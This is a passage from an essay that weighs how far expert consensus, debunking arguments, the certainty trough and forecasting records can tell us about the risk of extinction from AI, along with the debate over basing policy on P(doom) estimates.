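3. When many experts think that a danger is serious, it probably is.
4. So the danger is probably serious.

The second step is doubtful, because knowing how to build AI isn't the same as knowing whether it will cause a catastrophe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) says that assuming otherwise is like expecting a cement expert to know where a building's emergency exits should go. He uses the comparison against AI researchers who dismiss the danger, but it applies equally to Hinton, whose expertise is in neural networks. People who study the risk full time are better qualified, but those who think it is negligible rarely choose to study it.

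The third step depends on how the experts came to agree. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that any number of experts with the same cognitive biases are a poor substitute for evidence. This objection relies on biases that everyone has, so it would discredit expert agreement on every subject. A more specific worry is that the experts may have got their opinion from one another.

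Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence if they reached their judgements independently. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a researcher who studies the question is twice as likely to judge the danger real if it is real as if it isn't. One such judgement doubles the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Ten independent judgements multiply the original odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 91%. But if nine of the ten researchers are just repeating the first, their judgements add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 2%.

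| Independent judgements among the ten | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

The 1% and the doubling are invented, so these figures don't estimate the danger. They show that the same ten worried researchers could provide overwhelming evidence of danger or almost none.

Many members of the AI safety community read the same few authors, post on the same forums and depend on the same donor, so the views of hundreds of them may amount to only a few independent judgements. Researchers outside the community add more. Norbert Wiener gave his warning in 1960, decades before LessWrong, and Hinton and Bengio came to their views after long careers in mainstream AI. But Hinton and Bengio weren't fully independent either. Hinton had discussed the subject with Bostrom in 2015, Bengio had read Russell's book,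 and both were reacting to the same chatbots. Still, sharing evidence is less of a problem than copying an opinion. If ten radiologists agree about the same X-ray, they probably haven't misread it, but the machine could be faulty.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey are more independent still, since many have no tie to the community and they answered in private. But many had hardly thought about extinction before, so each answer should shift the odds by much less than a factor of two. The people who have thought hardest about the danger tend to be the least independent, so it is hard to get strong evidence from either group.

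Sceptics' judgements are evidence too. If five independent judgements each double the odds of extinction and three others each halve them, the net effect is two doublings, which raises a starting probability of 1% to about 4%. But sceptics also share textbooks and employers and talk to each other, so the judgements of unworried people in the same laboratory aren't independent either. Once both sides are discounted for this, expert opinion is a good reason to examine the arguments closely, but it can't replace them.

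### Explaining the doubters

Believers have debunking arguments of their own. Yampolskiy lists the reasons he thinks people doubt the danger from AI. Some have no training in the subject or the wrong training, some haven't read the literature, and some have met only weak versions of the arguments. Others belong to sceptics' organisations and are used to doubting everything. He also thinks *Terminator* films have made some researchers wary of anything that sounds like Hollywood.

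Yampolskiy particularly stresses conflicts of interest. He argues that AI researchers' careers, funding and shares depend on nobody hindering AI development, and compares the researchers to tobacco representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He also quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Baum suggests that people may reject evidence that machines will outperform them, because such machines could threaten their sense of their own worth.

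Most of these explanations have a counterpart on the other side.

| Supposed cause | Why believers believe | Why doubters doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Warnings attract investors and grants | Careers and shares depend on unhindered AI development |
| Company | Friends and forums reinforce the fear | Colleagues treat the fear as science fiction |
| Self-image | A high P(doom) shows commitment | Superior machines would make people feel less important |

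Since critics and believers can both fill in such a table, being able to fill it in proves little. It is more useful to ask, again, whether the same process would have produced the belief if the facts had been different. An executive with a fortune in AI shares might well deny a real danger. A tenured professor with no shares seems to have less reason to deny it, though the professor may want grants and colleagues' respect. Salaries can bias safety researchers too, since fewer people would fund them if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Yampolskiy acknowledges this and says he would benefit if his field flourished.

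He is less even-handed about expert opinion. He cites a "broad consensus" on the importance of addressing AI risk, shown by open letters with thousands of signatures. But he answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that it misreports their views and is irrelevant anyway, because "the facts are not subject to a vote". The second reply is correct, but it also applies to his open letters. He defines denial partly as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. Elsewhere he attributes that consensus to the AI safety community, most of whose members joined because they were worried.

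Yampolskiy also writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate are a good counterexample, since they studied the arguments at length and hardly changed their views.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that it is too simple to expect confidence in a technology from the people closest to it and fear from those who know nothing about it. His argument complicates the idea that the people nearest to a technology are the ones to trust.

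*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about his missile research, describes three groups. The people who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were often quite unsure of it. People who relied on that knowledge without producing it were more confident. The least confident were people hostile to the missiles, such as Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate who wanted the United States to depend more on bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group forms the trough.

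O'Donovan and colleagues applied this idea to AI. On questions about AI's future abilities, the engineers who train the largest models would be the producers, and the investors and officials who rely on their reports would be in the trough. Yann LeCun resembles Goldwater in one respect, because he doubts language models and prefers another route to human-level AI.

The comparison is harder to apply to extinction. A missile officer who doubted the guidance system doubted that the missile would work. Someone who is unsure about AI may doubt that it will ever become powerful, which is reassuring, or that anyone will be able to control it, which is worrying. The producers of the relevant knowledge are now people who study AI risk, and those in the trough would be the campaigners and donors who rely on them. Christiano and Hubinger fit this version fairly well, since both work on alignment and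 give estimates well short of certainty. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he produced much of the argument and is nearly certain of doom. A few well-known people are too small a sample to test the theory, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their main worry but didn't measure how certain they were.

Other research casts doubt on the trough. For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate producers from users, and found that the modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in their own models. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate science, quotes her report that some users complained of the modellers' "fortress mentality". Insiders at AI companies could have the same blind spots about how well their systems work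 or how dangerous they are.

Another good objection in the 2007 blog post is that people's views of the missiles depended on politics as well as distance, including which branch of the military they served in and whether they were running for president. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise conclude that people should be sceptical of assessors with political or financial stakes. But distance and stakes are different, and an engineer with shares in an AI company is as close to the technology as anyone and also has a great deal of money in it. The trough also describes how confident people are, not how accurate they are. The blogger thought that confidence in the missiles had been reasonable and that many of their critics had been politically motivated.

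### What forecasting records can show

Yampolskiy suggests a way around everyone's biases, in which scientists from outside the field would judge the evidence like a jury. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were not far from being one. Their median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the superforecasters' figure deserved more weight, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. (They also thought that both figures might be far too high.)

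Specialists have done better than superforecasters at predicting recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, also underestimated it. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

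The experts made some large mistakes too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Earlier checks of expert forecasts reached different conclusions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts that 352 AI experts had made in 2016 about 32 milestones and judged them, overall, "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. How well experts score evidently depends a good deal on which questions and years the scorer picks.

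Todd's results weaken one reason for preferring 0.38% to 3%, but they don't show that 3% is closer to the truth. In Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument, progress bears mainly on the first premise, that people will be able to build powerful AI agents. Someone who gives every premise 60% gets an answer of about 5%. If fast progress made them certain of the first premise and didn't affect the other five, their answer would rise only to about 8%. A good record of predicting progress would also support Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen equally, because both expected AI to become extremely powerful.

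We can still test the charge that worried people have simply fallen for hype by checking their forecasts. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of five benchmarks, including FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). They expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies ended up with, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. However, they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. On the whole, this mostly worried group did not exaggerate, at least over one year. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about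 as well as those who expected them later, so the scores don't show whose timelines were better.

Forecasts of extinction are much harder to score, both because nobody would survive to score a correct one and because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating the chance of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but telling the two apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on elections and benchmarks and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of thousands.

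Newer forecasting tools have a similar limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly their performance declines as questions become more unusual.

### Probabilities and policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's probability of extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of a large one. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no similar past events or reliable theory to work from, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave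 figures at least a hundred times smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that limits on AI development would burden people who don't share the fear of extinction. They don't object to forecasts of milestones, or to policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

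Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that putting probabilities on rare events is useful and can inform policy. One reason, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good defence of forecasting progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring forecasts of extinction. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. That seems unfair, since they say that unique events can have probabilities in principle, but that these particular estimates lack support.

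Aryeh Englander made a more damaging reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. Englander argued that if the danger can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that leaving AI development alone is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about that risk.

They answer, in effect, that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must first justify the restriction. Yampolskiy thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

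Englander accepted that governments should look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. A duty to report serious AI accidents would probably help in either case. A permanent ban on more powerful models makes sense only if the risk is fairly high, while leaving the companies alone makes sense only if it is very low.
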